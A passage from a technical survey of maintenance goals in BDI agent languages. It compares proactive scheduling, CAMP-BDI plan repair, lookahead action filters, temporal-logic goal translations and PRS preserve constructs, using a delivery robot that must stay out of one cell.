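Wu and colleagues compared their own scheduler with the reactive and proactive methods of Duff and colleagues, using a Mars rover scenario from the 2006 paper. The rover starts at a depot in the centre of a 20 × 20 grid and has to visit between 1 and 15 randomly chosen cells. Its battery holds 40 units, each move uses one, and the rover can recharge only at the depot.

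The reactive rover has to keep its charge above 20 units. The farthest corner is 20 moves from the depot, so this threshold is cautious enough for the whole grid, but it is wasteful near the centre, where a rover with 20 units left goes back to recharge even if the depot is only three moves away. The proactive rover only has to keep more charge than it needs to return from its current cell.

The scheduler uses Monte-Carlo tree search, which simulates many partly random continuations and picks the next action that leads to the best results. It can switch between the agent's intentions after every action and merge actions that several of them share. It also comes in a reactive and a proactive version, which gives four methods in all:

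- Over 100 runs, the reactive method of Duff and colleagues used the most battery power on average.
- Their proactive method used less.
- Both versions of the new scheduler used less still, and their advantage grew with the number of cells to visit.

Predicting the maintained condition helped within each pair. But even the reactive version of the scheduler did better than Duff and colleagues' proactive method, so looking ahead across all intentions mattered more here than using a proactive maintenance goal. Some of that gain came from merging shared actions, which has little to do with preventing failures.

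All four methods visited every cell, so Wu and colleagues compared them only on battery use. They don't report how often the maintained condition failed, which would be the most useful result for judging a goal to avoid something. They also don't give running times, although the scheduler runs 1,000 simulations (100 iterations of 10 each) to choose one action in every deliberation cycle.

The scheduler might not keep the delivery robot out of B either. A simulation ends when the agent has achieved all its achievement goals and no maintenance condition is violated. Both the short route and the detour meet this test, since both end with the robot in D. The published description doesn't specify whether a temporary violation along the way lowers a simulation's score. If it doesn't, nothing in the scoring favours the detour, which takes one more move.

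### Anticipating failed plans with CAMP-BDI

*Improving plan execution robustness through capability aware maintenance of plans* (White, Tate and Rovatsos, 2017) reports detailed figures on anticipating failure, but its system, CAMP-BDI, maintains plans rather than declared conditions. CAMP-BDI looks for steps in a plan that are likely to fail and changes the plan before the agent reaches them.

For each kind of action, the agent knows the preconditions, the effects and a confidence function, which estimates from its beliefs how likely the action is to succeed. After selecting an intention, and before executing its next step, the agent does the following:

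1. It checks the preconditions and the confidence of the first action in the plan against its current beliefs.
2. It adds the effects of that action to a copy of its beliefs, checks the next action against the result, and continues through the plan.
3. It lists every action whose preconditions don't hold or whose confidence is below a threshold.
4. It goes through the list until it has repaired one problem, either by adding steps that restore the preconditions or by replacing part of the plan.

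For example, a truck plans to drive to its destination through a town called F, and the road beyond F floods. If the truck discovers the flood only when it fails to leave F, it has to drive back. An agent that checks the plan beforehand can change route earlier. Unlike the method of Duff and colleagues, CAMP-BDI also responds to changes that the agent didn't cause, provided they appear in its beliefs.

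White and colleagues tested the system on simulated deliveries in a region with floods, landslips and danger zones. They compared it with agents that made a new plan after each failure and with agents that did nothing about failures. Each system attempted 100 deliveries in each of ten runs. The experiment varied the probability that a failed action would cause further harm, such as a damaged truck or destroyed cargo:

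| | Harm in 20% of cases | Harm in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed, CAMP-BDI | about 95% | about 95% |
| Deliveries completed, replanning after failure | 61.9% | 26.6% |
| Deliveries completed, no response to failure | 19.5% | 8.6% |
| Successful actions, CAMP-BDI | 99.78% | 99.70% |
| Successful actions, replanning after failure | 90.90% | 86.66% |
| Planner calls per completed delivery, CAMP-BDI | 9.91 | 11.03 |
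| Planner calls per completed delivery, replanning after failure | 5.642 | 19.91 |

CAMP-BDI took about 16 actions to make a delivery. If each action succeeds 99.7% of the time, the chance that all 16 succeed is about 95%. At 90% per action, that chance is less than 20%, so the replanning agents usually had to recover from at least one failure, often with a damaged truck.

Prediction took more planning overall than replanning at the 80% setting. CAMP-BDI made fewer planner calls per completed delivery, but it completed more than three times as many deliveries. Multiplying calls per delivery by deliveries completed gives roughly 1,000 calls per run for CAMP-BDI and 500 for replanning. The extra planning was probably worth it in this simulation.

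The experiment's design also favours prevention, because a failed action had at least a 20% chance of causing each type of harm that could apply. If failures were harmless, replanning afterwards might be better. White and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms have drawbacks, but their results don't separate necessary repairs from unnecessary ones.

The confidence threshold controls the balance between the two kinds of error. The agent repairs an action when its confidence in that action is below the threshold, so a higher threshold makes it repair more often. Actions whose failure would be severe therefore need a higher threshold, although White and colleagues suggest a lower one to make the agent repair them more often.

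They also concede that no agent can anticipate every failure, especially when something changes during an action, and that some reactive recovery will probably always be necessary. This is also why there is both an R and a P.

CAMP-BDI would not keep the delivery robot out of B. The moves from A to B and from B to D are both likely to succeed, so the agent would find nothing to repair. White and colleagues assume that the method for generating plans will produce plans that comply with the agent's maintenance goals, and CAMP-BDI does not itself enforce them. Their evidence supports checking a plan before running it, but to avoid B the agent would have to check for visits to B as well as for steps that might fail.

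### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) and *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describe agents with a module for proactive behaviour. In an example from the 2026 paper, the module responds when less than 10% of a message buffer is free. It considers goals that could help, such as clearing old messages, enlarging the buffer or asking other agents to send less, and chooses one that is feasible and permitted.

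In Duff and colleagues' terms, this is reactive, because the condition "at least 10% of the buffer is free" has already failed. The margin may still prevent lost messages, as the museum robot's battery threshold prevents an empty battery. The main difference from the six-argument construct is that the agent chooses among several recovery goals instead of having a single one, R. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* also has the agent weigh the costs and benefits of each option.

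Machine learning could improve the prediction. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* proposes, as future work, a model that predicts how the environment will change and detects when a goal is about to become unreachable, so that the agent can stop early. The proposal concerns achievement goals, but a similar model could serve as π for a maintenance goal. It might then predict the dust storm, which none of the rover's plans causes, though it would also raise false alarms.

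## How can an agent rule out its own actions that would break the condition?

A preventative goal doesn't reliably keep the delivery robot out of B, because the interpreter may still execute `move(b)` first. A maintenance goal can instead restrict which actions the agent may choose. In *Using Temporal Logic to Integrate Goals and Qualitative Preferences into Agent Programming*, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2009) treat goals as hard constraints on the choice of action and add preferences as soft constraints. In their 2007 proposal for maintenance goals, they argue that the agent has to look ahead, simulating possible future actions, so that it doesn't choose one that leads to a violation.

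Planning researchers use similar constraints. *Multi-valued Action Languages in CLP(FD)* (2009), a paper on describing planning problems with numerical constraints, gives the example `always(fuel > 0)`, which requires fuel to stay above zero in every state a plan passes through. A planner works out the whole plan before execution starts, so it can reject any plan that breaks the condition. A BDI agent often chooses its next step before working out the rest, so it has to simulate what might follow.

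### Which actions are permitted

GOAL is a convenient language for such a filter. De Boer and colleagues took the idea that a program is a set of actions rather than a fixed sequence from UNITY, a language for concurrent programs. At each step, a GOAL agent may execute any action whose condition its beliefs and goals satisfy, so the filter only has to remove some of these actions before the agent picks one.

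The definition below is a reconstruction of the lookahead idea for the robot example, not Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's own wording. Let m be a mental state, Opt(m) the actions available in it, and m[a] the mental state that the agent predicts after action a. Let φ be the condition to maintain. Then:

$$\text{Safe}_0(m) \iff \text{Bel}(m) \models \varphi$$

$$\text{Safe}_{n+1}(m) \iff \text{Bel}(m) \models \varphi \ \text{ and } \ \big(m \text{ has no achievement goals, or } \text{Safe}_n(m[a]) \text{ for some } a \in \text{Opt}(m)\big)$$

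$$\text{Perm}_n(m) = \{a \in \text{Opt}(m) : \text{Safe}_{n-1}(m[a])\}$$

Safe_n(m) means that the agent can take n more actions, or finish its work sooner, without φ failing. Perm_n(m) is the set of actions that an agent with n-step lookahead may choose.

For the robot, φ is ¬p. While it has the goal to be in D, it may drive along any road that leaves its current cell, and the roads are one-way, as on the original map. In A it has three options:

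- `move(b)` leads to a state in which p is true. One-step lookahead removes it.
- `move(c)` leads to C, where ¬p holds, so the robot may choose it.
- `move(f)` leads to F, where ¬p also holds, so the robot may choose this too.

If the robot picks `move(f)`, its only option in F is `move(b)`, which the filter removes. The robot is then stuck in F with the delivery goal still in its goal base and no permitted action.

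With two-step lookahead, the robot permits `move(f)` only if Safe₁ holds in F. Safe₁ doesn't hold there, because the delivery is unfinished and the only road out of F leads to B. The robot therefore removes `move(f)` while it is still in A. That leaves `move(c)`, and from C the road continues through E to D.

### What follows from the definition

The robot with one-step lookahead got stuck, but it never entered B. More generally, if φ holds at the start and the agent executes only permitted actions, φ holds after each action, because every version of Safe requires it. One step of lookahead is therefore enough to guarantee □φ, and a longer horizon only helps the agent avoid getting stuck.

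The guarantee depends on some strong assumptions:

- The agent's beliefs are right, and so are its predictions of what each action does.
- Nothing but the agent's own actions changes the condition.
- The agent can stand still without breaking the condition when it has no permitted action.

The last one is harmless for a robot in a cell, but not for a drone that should keep its charge above 10%. Hovering uses charge, so the drone needs a longer horizon even to satisfy □φ, and its model has to treat hovering as an action with effects.

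A longer horizon never permits more actions than a shorter one. Any state that is safe for n + 1 steps is also safe for n, since the agent can follow the same course of action and stop one step earlier. The set of safe states therefore shrinks or stays the same as n grows. Once two consecutive sets are equal, all later sets are the same, because the same rule computes each set from the previous one.

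On the robot's map, Safe₀ holds everywhere except in B, and Safe₁ also excludes F. Safe₂ excludes the same two cells as Safe₁, so looking three or more moves ahead would not change the robot's choice in A.

An agent that starts in this final set and has a long enough horizon never gets stuck before it finishes, but it may never finish. If the road between A and C ran both ways, the robot could drive back and forth between them forever, and every move would be permitted. GOAL's fairness assumption wouldn't prevent this, because the agent might schedule `move(e)` only while the robot is in A, where it has to skip that action.

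### How far to look

A dead end can be longer than one cell. If F were a corridor of five cells in which the robot couldn't turn round, the robot would need six-step lookahead to avoid entering it. With five-step lookahead it would drive in, because it could make five moves without entering B.

Conditions on fuel or charge can need an even longer horizon. Suppose the robot uses one unit of charge per move, can recharge only at a depot, and is eight moves from the depot with nine units left. If it turns back now, it arrives with one unit. If it drives one cell further before turning back, it runs out on the ninth move, one cell short of the depot. The agent must therefore look at least nine steps ahead to rule out driving further.

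The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With b options in every state, the agent may have to simulate

b + b² + … + bⁿ

actions before it takes a single step. With three options, that is 12 simulated actions for a horizon of two, 363 for five and 88,572 for ten. The agent can save time by moving on to the next option as soon as it finds one safe continuation, so the search is slowest when there isn't one. It can also store its result for each state, which helps a great deal on a map with six cells. It helps less when dozens of variables describe the state, for the same reason that Baral and Eiter's algorithm becomes expensive there.

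A better condition can replace a longer horizon. If the programmer tells the delivery robot to stay out of both B and F, one-step lookahead is enough to find the detour. Similarly, the condition "the charge is greater than the number of moves to the depot" lets the robot recognise the point of no return one move ahead. The search is still needed, but the programmer can do it once, before the robot starts, if the map doesn't change.

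### When the robot may wait

The two-step result depends on the robot having nothing else to do in F. If the program includes the action `wait`, the robot can stay in F forever without breaking ¬p. The filter then permits `move(f)` at every horizon, and the parcel may never arrive.

An agent that can stop may be left stranded even if it satisfies `always(fuel > 0)`, which *Multi-valued Action Languages in CLP(FD)* offers as a guarantee against this. A vehicle that parks with one unit of fuel left, when it needs two to reach the nearest pump, satisfies the condition for as long as it stays parked. Planning problems normally exclude this case because the plan must also reach an achievement goal.

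An agent can do something similar by permitting an action only if some continuation reaches its achievement goal within the horizon without breaking φ. The table shows which moves the robot may choose in A under each rule:

| Rule | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoid B, no waiting | `move(c)`, `move(f)` | `move(c)` | `move(c)` |
| avoid B, waiting allowed | `move(c)`, `move(f)` | `move(c)`, `move(f)` | `move(c)`, `move(f)` |
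| avoid B and reach D within the horizon | none | none | `move(c)` |

A short horizon makes the last rule too strict, because the detour takes three moves and a robot that looks only two moves ahead can't see that the detour ends in D. The rule also needs a longer horizon on larger maps, even if they have no dead ends.

### When the constraint blocks the achievement goal

Suppose the road from C to E is closed and the robot knows it. Every route to D then goes through B. The 2007 proposal covers this case, in which maintenance goals are so restrictive that every way of satisfying the achievement goals would violate them. It considers revising the achievement goals, so the robot would have to revise its delivery goal and keep the ban on B.

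The simplest revision is to drop the delivery goal. The robot could also replace it with a weaker one, such as taking the parcel to C for someone else to collect. In GOAL, an agent already has some weaker goals. If its goal is "parcels 1 and 2 are delivered", each delivery is also a separate goal, because GOAL adds whatever follows from a goal unless the agent already believes it. If only the delivery of parcel 2 is blocked, the agent can drop that goal and the conjunction and still deliver parcel 1.

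The agent should know that the goal is blocked before it revises anything. If waiting is not an option, an empty set of permitted actions shows that the goal is blocked, whatever the horizon, as long as the agent's model is right, because every course of action then breaks φ or gets stuck before the agent has achieved its goals. With the C–E road closed, the robot discovers this in A if it looks two steps ahead. If it looks only one step ahead, it may not discover this until it is in C or F, when it can no longer turn back.

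If the rule requires the robot to reach D within the horizon, an empty set of permitted actions may mean only that the horizon is too short. On the original map, a robot that looked two moves ahead would give up its delivery even though the detour was open. It should search five moves ahead to be certain, because a shortest route on a map of six cells never visits a cell twice and so takes at most five moves. However, if waiting is allowed and the robot checks only for violations, it always has a permitted action, so it never finds a reason to revise a goal it cannot reach.

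The robot may also be blocked because its program lacks a suitable plan. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (2024) notes that the widely used BDI languages and platforms don't support generating new plans at run time with AI planning techniques. If the robot's plan library contains only `move(b); move(d)`, lookahead rejects its only plan for the delivery even though the detour is open. Dropping the goal would then be a mistake, and the programmer should add a plan that takes the detour.

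In these languages, the agent also has to look ahead when it selects a plan. If it checks only when the next action is `move(b)`, it will already have committed to the short route and will have to abandon that plan. The delay does no harm in A, but it would if the plan had started with a few moves down a one-way road.

A blocked road can reopen, but an agent that has deleted its delivery goal won't notice that the goal is achievable again. Making the goal inactive instead of deleting it avoids this, though the agent then has to check from time to time whether the road is still blocked.

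All of this assumes that the robot should fail to deliver rather than enter B. That is clearly right if B is a pit, but it may not be if B is a freshly mopped floor. In the 2009 framework of Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, the programmer could instead make "always outside B" a preference, which influences the robot's choice without ruling anything out. The robot would then take the detour when it is open and the short route when it isn't. The programmer therefore has to decide whether "avoid B" is a strict requirement or a preference, because the two robots behave identically until the detour closes.

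### Goals about whole sequences of states

The filter keeps achievement and maintenance goals separate and uses them differently. A temporally extended goal can combine both in a single formula about a sequence of states. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* gives the example of travelling to a location while never exceeding a gradient of 5%. For the delivery robot, the corresponding formula is ◇d ∧ □¬p.

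According to the same paper, PRS already supported both reachability and invariant goals in 1987, but the developer had to write meta-plans (plans that control how the agent uses its other plans) to make the agent respect them. In 2009, Hindriks, van der Hoek and van Riemsdijk extended GOAL with temporally extended goals, which the agent could use to choose its actions.

Such goals need a different test for when the agent has finished, because beliefs about the current state alone can't settle □¬p. Planners have a technique for this called progression, which splits a formula into a part about now and a part about later. With ○ for "in the next state", it uses two equivalences:

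◇φ ≡ φ ∨ ○◇φ

□φ ≡ φ ∧ ○□φ

After each action, the agent checks the part about now and keeps whatever remains for later. Here is what happens to the robot's goal on the two routes:

| Robot's position | What remains of ◇d | What remains of □¬p |
|---|---|---|
| A, at the start | ◇d | □¬p |
| C, then E | ◇d | □¬p |
| D, by the detour | nothing, achieved | □¬p |
| B, by the short route | ◇d | false, violated for good |

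The agent drops ◇d when it reaches D but keeps □¬p for the next delivery. Both parts behave as they should, and the programmer doesn't have to write separate rules for dropping each one. No information is lost, because a trace satisfies the original formula exactly when the rest of the trace satisfies the remaining formula.

The agent can also use the formula to choose actions, by rejecting any move after which the remaining formula is false. On its own, this test is no better than one-step lookahead. In F, the remaining formula is still ◇d ∧ □¬p. A test for logical consistency wouldn't reject `move(f)`, because the formula contains nothing about the map and so can still logically come true. The agent has to combine the formula with its model of the roads to find that no route from F satisfies both parts. Writing the two goals as one formula does make the aim of the search clear. The robot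 needs a route that reaches D, so waiting in F doesn't count, even if it is allowed.

### Violations that lookahead misses

The filter restricts only the agent's own actions. It cannot stop someone from pushing the robot from A into B, because the robot does not choose that move.

The robot could include other people's actions in its simulation and treat a state as safe only if nothing they do there would break the condition. But if a push is possible at any moment, the robot's starting state, A, is unsafe, so no choice of actions could guarantee □¬p. Even where a guarantee is possible, the agent has to consider every combination of its own actions and everyone else's, which requires more computation and will often leave it with fewer permitted moves.

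Even if every agent uses lookahead, their combined actions can violate the condition. Suppose that two robots should never be in cell B at the same time. Both see that B is empty, predict that they would be alone there, and drive in. Each correctly predicted the effect of its own move but assumed that the other robot would stay put. To prevent this, they need to coordinate, for example by reserving B before entering it.

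A wrong model of the agent's own actions is just as harmful. If the floor in A is slippery, `move(c)` may take the robot into B. A model that gives C as the only result will permit the move every time. With a 1% chance of slipping on each delivery, the robot has about a 63% chance of entering B at least once in 100 deliveries. If the model includes the slip, the programmer must either accept some risk or forbid every move that might end in B, which would leave this robot with no permitted move in A.

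The filter can also prevent the robot from recovering after a violation. Suppose that B consists of two cells and that someone has pushed the robot into the inner one, which can only be left through the outer one. The robot's only useful move ends in a state where p is still true, so the filter removes it and the robot has to stay in B. If the robot has no delivery to make, it has no reason to move anyway, because a filter can only remove options, not add them. The robot therefore still needs a recovery goal for getting out of B, and the filter has to exempt that goal's actions until ¬p holds again.

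## How can a condition be kept only for a period or during a task?

So far the delivery robot's ban on B has been permanent, but most bans are temporary. If a cleaner has just mopped B, the robot should stay out until the floor is dry, and then it can take the short route again. The formula for this is ¬p U dry, where "dry" means the floor in B is dry.

### Staying out until the floor is dry

By the definition of U, ¬p U dry is true if the floor is dry at some position k and the robot is outside B at every position before k. Some consequences are easy to overlook:

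- If the floor is dry at position 0, the formula is true whatever the robot does.
- The robot may be in B at position k, so it can drive in at the very step at which the floor becomes dry.
- Nothing after k matters. If the cleaner mops again the next day, the old goal doesn't cover it.
- The floor has to become dry at some point.

The last one is often more than the programmer meant. If the floor never dries and the robot never enters B, the formula is false, although the robot did nothing wrong. Logicians therefore also use a weak until, W, which drops this requirement:

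φ W τ ≡ □φ ∨ (φ U τ)

Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of formulas for common requirements, contains both operators. To say that P is false after Q until R, it uses W. To say that P is false before R, it uses ◇R → (¬P U R), which requires nothing at all if R never happens. The three versions agree whenever the floor does become dry. If it never does, they give these verdicts:

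| | Robot never enters B | Robot enters B |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p U dry | false | false |
| ¬p W dry | **true** | false |
| ◇dry → (¬p U dry) | **true** | **true** |

W is usually the right choice for an instruction to avoid B. The third version lifts the ban if the floor stays wet forever, and the robot can't know in advance whether it will.

Dastani and colleagues use U. In one of their examples, a personal assistant program should not book travel until the budget is approved, which they write as (¬bookTravel) U budgetApproved. They allow for the case in which the agent has no control over approval and can only wait. If approval never comes, the assistant violates the formula even if it books nothing. Winikoff, Dastani and van Riemsdijk's earlier outline of the same work, *A unified interaction-aware goal framework*, calls this type of goal "refrain from φ until τ". In ordinary English, that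 phrase sounds more like W.

### Translating temporal goals into basic goals

φ U τ is one of five patterns that Dastani and colleagues define for goals about more than one state:

| Formula | When φ has to hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| □φ | always | stay out of B for good |
| φ U τ | from now until τ | stay out of B until the floor is dry |
| ◇(τ ∧ □φ) | always, from some moment at which τ holds | get to D, and stay out of B from then on |
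| ◇(τ ∧ (φ U τ′)) | from some moment at which τ holds until τ′ | schedule a meeting, then keep the participants available until it takes place |
| □(τ → (φ U τ′)) | each time τ holds, until τ′ | whenever the floor is wet, stay out of B until it is dry |

The conditions φ, τ and τ′ can't contain temporal operators themselves.

Dastani and colleagues translate each pattern into two basic goals that several languages already have in some form. This avoids rebuilding much of the language, which would be necessary if agents could have arbitrary temporal formulas as goals. A(φ) is a goal to achieve φ, and M(φ, τ) is a goal to keep φ true until τ. M(φ, false) has no end, because "false" never holds. Unlike the reactive maintenance goal M(φ) of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, M(φ, τ) is supposed to prevent φ from becoming false.

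The agent has one goal base for the temporal formulas and another for the basic goals. For each formula, it tests a condition against its beliefs and then does the following:

| Temporal goal | Test | If the test succeeds | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| ◇φ | φ | drop it | drop it, add A(φ) |
| □φ | φ | drop it, add M(φ, false) | suspend it, add A(φ) |
| φ U τ | φ | drop it, add M(φ, τ) | suspend it, add A(φ) |
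| ◇(τ ∧ □φ) | φ ∧ τ | drop it, add M(φ, false) | suspend it, add A(φ ∧ τ) |
| ◇(τ ∧ (φ U τ′)) | φ ∧ τ | drop it, add M(φ, τ′) | suspend it, add A(φ ∧ τ) |
| □(τ → (φ U τ′)) | φ ∧ τ | suspend it, add M(φ, τ′) | nothing |

A temporal goal enters its goal base suspended. If the test fails at that point, the agent adds the achievement goal immediately. When the test succeeds, the agent activates the temporal goal, and only then applies the third column. For ◇φ, the programmer must specify when to activate the goal, for example always. The agent can drop most of these goals so early because a basic goal replaces them.

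Choosing the wrong row can give the agent a goal the programmer didn't intend. If the programmer writes the wet-floor rule as ◇(wet ∧ (¬p U dry)), following the fifth row, and the floor is dry, the test fails and the agent adds A(¬p ∧ wet). The robot then has the goal of making the floor wet. The fifth row is meant for a τ that the agent should bring about, such as scheduling a meeting.

The sixth row waits for τ instead, which is right for a wet floor, but it never adds an achievement goal. If the robot is in B when the cleaner starts mopping, the test fails and the robot gets no goal that would make it leave. Dastani and colleagues exclude this case from their correctness result because the formula is already false and no program could make it true. That is correct, but the robot should still get off the wet floor.

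The third row ignores τ when it tests φ. If the robot is in B when the floor is already dry, ¬p U dry is satisfied, but the agent still adds A(¬p) and drives the robot out unnecessarily.

### The robot that starts in B

Suppose the robot is in B, can reverse into A, and receives the goal □¬p:

| Step | Beliefs | Temporal goals | Basic goals | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **at(b)** | none | none | adopt □¬p as suspended, add A(¬p) |
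| 2 | **at(b)** | □¬p suspended | A(¬p) | `move(a)` |
| 3 | at(a) | □¬p suspended | A(¬p) | activate □¬p, since ¬p holds |
| 4 | at(a) | □¬p active | A(¬p) | drop □¬p, add M(¬p, false) |
| 5 | at(a) | none | A(¬p), M(¬p, false) | drop A(¬p), since ¬p holds |
| 6 | at(a) | none | M(¬p, false) | from here on, stay out of B |

The robot first achieves ¬p and then maintains it. The achievement goal alone would also have got the robot out of B, but the robot would have had no goal to stay out after step 5.

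The trace starts in B, so □¬p is already false. This doesn't conflict with Dastani and colleagues' result for □φ, which applies only from a state in which the goal is active and the agent believes φ. In this run, that is the state before step 4, because the goal is suspended until then.

The run as a whole satisfies ◇□¬p, which means that from some moment on the robot is always outside B. This matches the translation table, where the fourth row translates ◇□φ when τ is "true" and then has the same entries as the row for □φ. A programmer who writes □¬p therefore gets ◇□¬p if the robot starts in the wrong place. This is weaker than □¬p, but much stronger than the □◇¬p of a reactive maintenance goal, which allows the robot to keep returning to B.

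When a condition has an end point, the diamond can make the formula true even if the condition was not kept. ◇(¬p U dry) is equivalent to ◇dry, because ¬p U dry is true at the moment when the floor is dry, wherever the robot has been. Similarly, ◇(scheduled ∧ (available U meeting)) is true if the meeting is still marked as scheduled when it takes place, even if the participants were unavailable for weeks beforehand. The translation is stricter than the formula, since the agent starts maintaining availability as soon as the meeting is scheduled and everyone is available.

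### What the correctness proof assumes

For each of the six formulas, Dastani and colleagues prove that if the temporal goal is active, the agent's beliefs from then on satisfy the formula. For □φ and φ U τ, the agent also has to believe φ at that moment. The proof for □φ is short:

1. □φ is active and the agent believes φ, so it drops □φ and adds M(φ, false).
2. By assumption, an agent with the active goal M(φ, false) believes φ at every later position.
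3. The agent also believes φ now, so □φ is true from now on.

The result depends almost entirely on step 2, which assumes that the condition of a basic maintenance goal never fails. The proof shows that the translation combines basic goals correctly, but whoever implements M must keep the robot out of B. Dastani and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because an agent can use lookahead, but lookahead cannot stop someone from pushing the robot into B.

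The assumption for M(φ, τ) is even stronger, because it requires both that φ holds until τ and that τ occurs. Filtering the robot's actions can't dry the floor, and the table doesn't add a goal to achieve τ either. Replacing U with W in the assumption would solve this. The agent would then only have to keep φ true for as long as τ hasn't occurred, and the proof would establish φ W τ. M(φ, false) would no longer need the paper's separate clause, since φ W false is equivalent to □φ.

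The rules for processing goals must also take precedence over the rules for executing actions. Otherwise, the robot could leave B in step 2 of the run above and drive back in before it had added M(¬p, false).

In the meeting example, M does not make the agent restore a condition that fails. Dastani and colleagues say that if a key participant can no longer attend, the agent should negotiate a new time. By then, however, the agent has dropped the temporal goal and has only M(available, meeting). The rules suspend this goal when the agent believes neither "available" nor "meeting", and reactivate it when one of them holds again. No rule adds A(available), so nothing makes the agent negotiate. The proof isn't affected, because it assumes that participants never become unavailable. But renegotiation was the reason for wanting more than an achievement goal, and a programmer would have to add a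 recovery goal to get it.

In their earlier outline, Winikoff and colleagues call the assumptions "somewhat ideal" because other goals might interfere. They suggest giving a goal *in-conditions*, which must hold while the agent pursues it. One goal interferes with another if both are active and the effects of the first imply that an in-condition of the second is false. The agent can then suspend or drop one of the two goals, or adopt a goal that resolves the conflict.

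For the robot, ¬p could be an in-condition of the goal to wait for the floor to dry. If every delivery route went through B, the agent would suspend the delivery until the floor was dry. But the robot can also deliver by the detour, so the effects of the delivery goal don't imply p. The check would have to use the effects of the chosen plan to detect the conflict with the short route.

### Preserving a condition during a task in PRS

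Often the natural period for a condition is the length of a task, such as "stay out of B during this delivery". PRS has two constructs for this, which de Silva and colleagues formalise. Both take a task !e and a condition φ:

- *Passive preserve*, PRp(!e, φ), aborts the task if φ fails.
- *Active preserve*, PRa(!e, φ), suspends the task if φ fails, adopts the goal !φ to restore the condition, and then resumes.

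Passive preserve suits a condition without which the task is pointless. If the parcel falls off, for example, the robot has no reason to drive on to D. Active preserve suits a condition the robot can restore before it carries on, such as a charged battery.

Two rules contain most of the difference. P is what remains of the task once the agent has started it, and *nil* is a finished program. The rule for an aborted passive preserve is:

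$$\frac{P \notin \{\textit{nil},\, !e\} \qquad \text{Bel} \not\models \varphi \ \text{ or } P \text{ is blocked}}{[\text{Bel}, \textit{Acts}, \text{PRp}(P, \varphi)] \rightarrow [\text{Bel}, \textit{Acts}, ?\textit{false}]}$$

The test ?*false* can never succeed, so the task fails. For an active preserve, write Susp(R, T) for "recovery R is running while T is suspended":

$$\frac{P \notin \{\textit{nil},\, !e\} \qquad \text{Bel} \not\models \varphi}{[\text{Bel}, \textit{Acts}, \text{PRa}(P, \varphi)] \rightarrow [\text{Bel}, \textit{Acts}, \text{Susp}(!\varphi,\, \text{PRa}(P, \varphi))]}$$

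When the recovery finishes, another rule turns Susp(*nil*, PRa(P, φ)) back into PRa(P, φ). If the recovery gets stuck, the whole task fails.

Suppose the robot is in A with the task of being at D and the condition ¬p. It has its two original delivery plans, and a third plan, `move(a)`, that gets it out of B. Under active preserve, one run goes like this:

1. The agent finds both delivery plans in its library.
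2. It selects the short route and keeps the detour as an alternative.
3. It executes `move(b)` and now believes p.
4. It suspends the delivery and adopts the goal !¬p.
5. It executes `move(a)`, which completes the recovery.
6. It resumes the delivery. The next action in the plan is `move(d)`, which is impossible from A.
7. It falls back on the detour and delivers the parcel.

Under passive preserve, the run ends at step 4, when the agent aborts the delivery. The agent also drops the detour, because the list of alternatives is part of the task. The robot stays in B, as it did when p was the failure condition of its delivery goal.

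Active preserve works better here than the reactive maintenance goal M(¬p), under which the robot could drive in and out of B forever. Once PRS selects a plan, it removes that plan from the list of alternatives, so the robot can't choose the short route twice within one delivery. The next delivery starts with the full list, so the robot can choose the short route again.

The choice of recovery plan also matters. If the robot leaves B by `move(d)`, it arrives in D and the condition holds again. The resumed plan then tries `move(d)` again, which is impossible from D, and the detour isn't applicable because it starts in A. The task fails even though the robot is where it should be, because PRS doesn't test whether a task's result already holds.

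If the robot starts in B, passive preserve fails before the robot has moved. Active preserve first gets the robot out of B and then starts the delivery, much like the achieve-then-maintain translation.

### What the PRS theorems guarantee

De Silva and colleagues prove four theorems about what holds after each turn of the agent's cycle. They call an agent's state *sound* if three conditions hold:

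- For every preserve that isn't suspended, the agent believes the condition, and the task can take another step.
- Every recovery in progress can take another step.
- No program is still waiting for a condition that the agent already believes.

By the first theorem, a cycle that starts in a sound state also ends in one. If `move(b)` makes p true, the agent aborts or suspends the delivery within the same cycle, before it executes another action of that task. This also applies to the last action, because the interpreter tests the condition after that action and before it closes the plan.

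The second theorem concerns waiting, and the other two limit when a preserve can be removed or suspended and when a suspension can end. An agent removes or suspends a running preserve only if the condition fails, the task can take no further step (because it has finished or is stuck), or an enclosing task has ended. A suspended preserve stays suspended until the agent has completed the recovery and believes the condition holds again, or the recovery gets stuck, or an enclosing task ends.

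None of the theorems guarantees that φ stays true or that the agent will restore it. If B is a pit, the recovery gets stuck and the task fails. If the recovery plan keeps finishing without getting the robot out, the agent keeps restarting it, with no limit on attempts. The agent can also respond late when something other than the task breaks the condition. In the published rules, an outside change arrives as a new event, and a plan for that event has to update the agent's beliefs. After a push into B, the delivery could therefore continue for a few steps before the agent believes p.

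A PRS programmer can also express "stay out of B until the floor is dry" by making waiting the task. The program WT(φ) does nothing until the agent believes φ. If the only plan for the task `await_dry` is WT(dry), then PRa(!await_dry, ¬p) monitors ¬p until the floor is dry, or forever if it never dries, as W requires. PRa doesn't block a delivery that runs as a separate intention, so if the delivery takes the robot into B, PRa can only get it out afterwards.

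De Silva and colleagues write that a straightforward mapping, which they don't spell out, can encode all of Dastani and colleagues' goal types in PRS. They also acknowledge that their semantics has no way to predict that a condition will fail. An encoding can therefore reproduce the order of the basic goals, but the preserve constructs respond only once φ is false, so they don't satisfy the assumption about M(φ, τ).

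### Checking the whole task in advance

*Agent planning programs* (De Giacomo, Gerevini and colleagues, 2016) also attaches a condition to a task, but its method looks for a suitable plan before the agent starts. Each instruction in an agent planning program has three parts: a guard γ that must be true for the agent to choose the instruction, a goal φ to achieve, and a condition ψ to maintain on the way. For the delivery, γ is "true", φ is d and ψ is ¬p.

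A plan carries out the instruction if φ holds in the last state and ψ holds in every earlier state. As with ◇d ∧ □¬p, only the detour qualifies.

This is the until formula again, ¬p U d. The strong version is appropriate here because the agent is responsible for reaching D, whereas it wasn't responsible for drying the floor. As with U, the condition may fail in the last state, so a single move from A into B satisfies "be in B, staying outside B on the way". To require the condition in the last state too, a programmer writes ψ⁺ instead of ψ.

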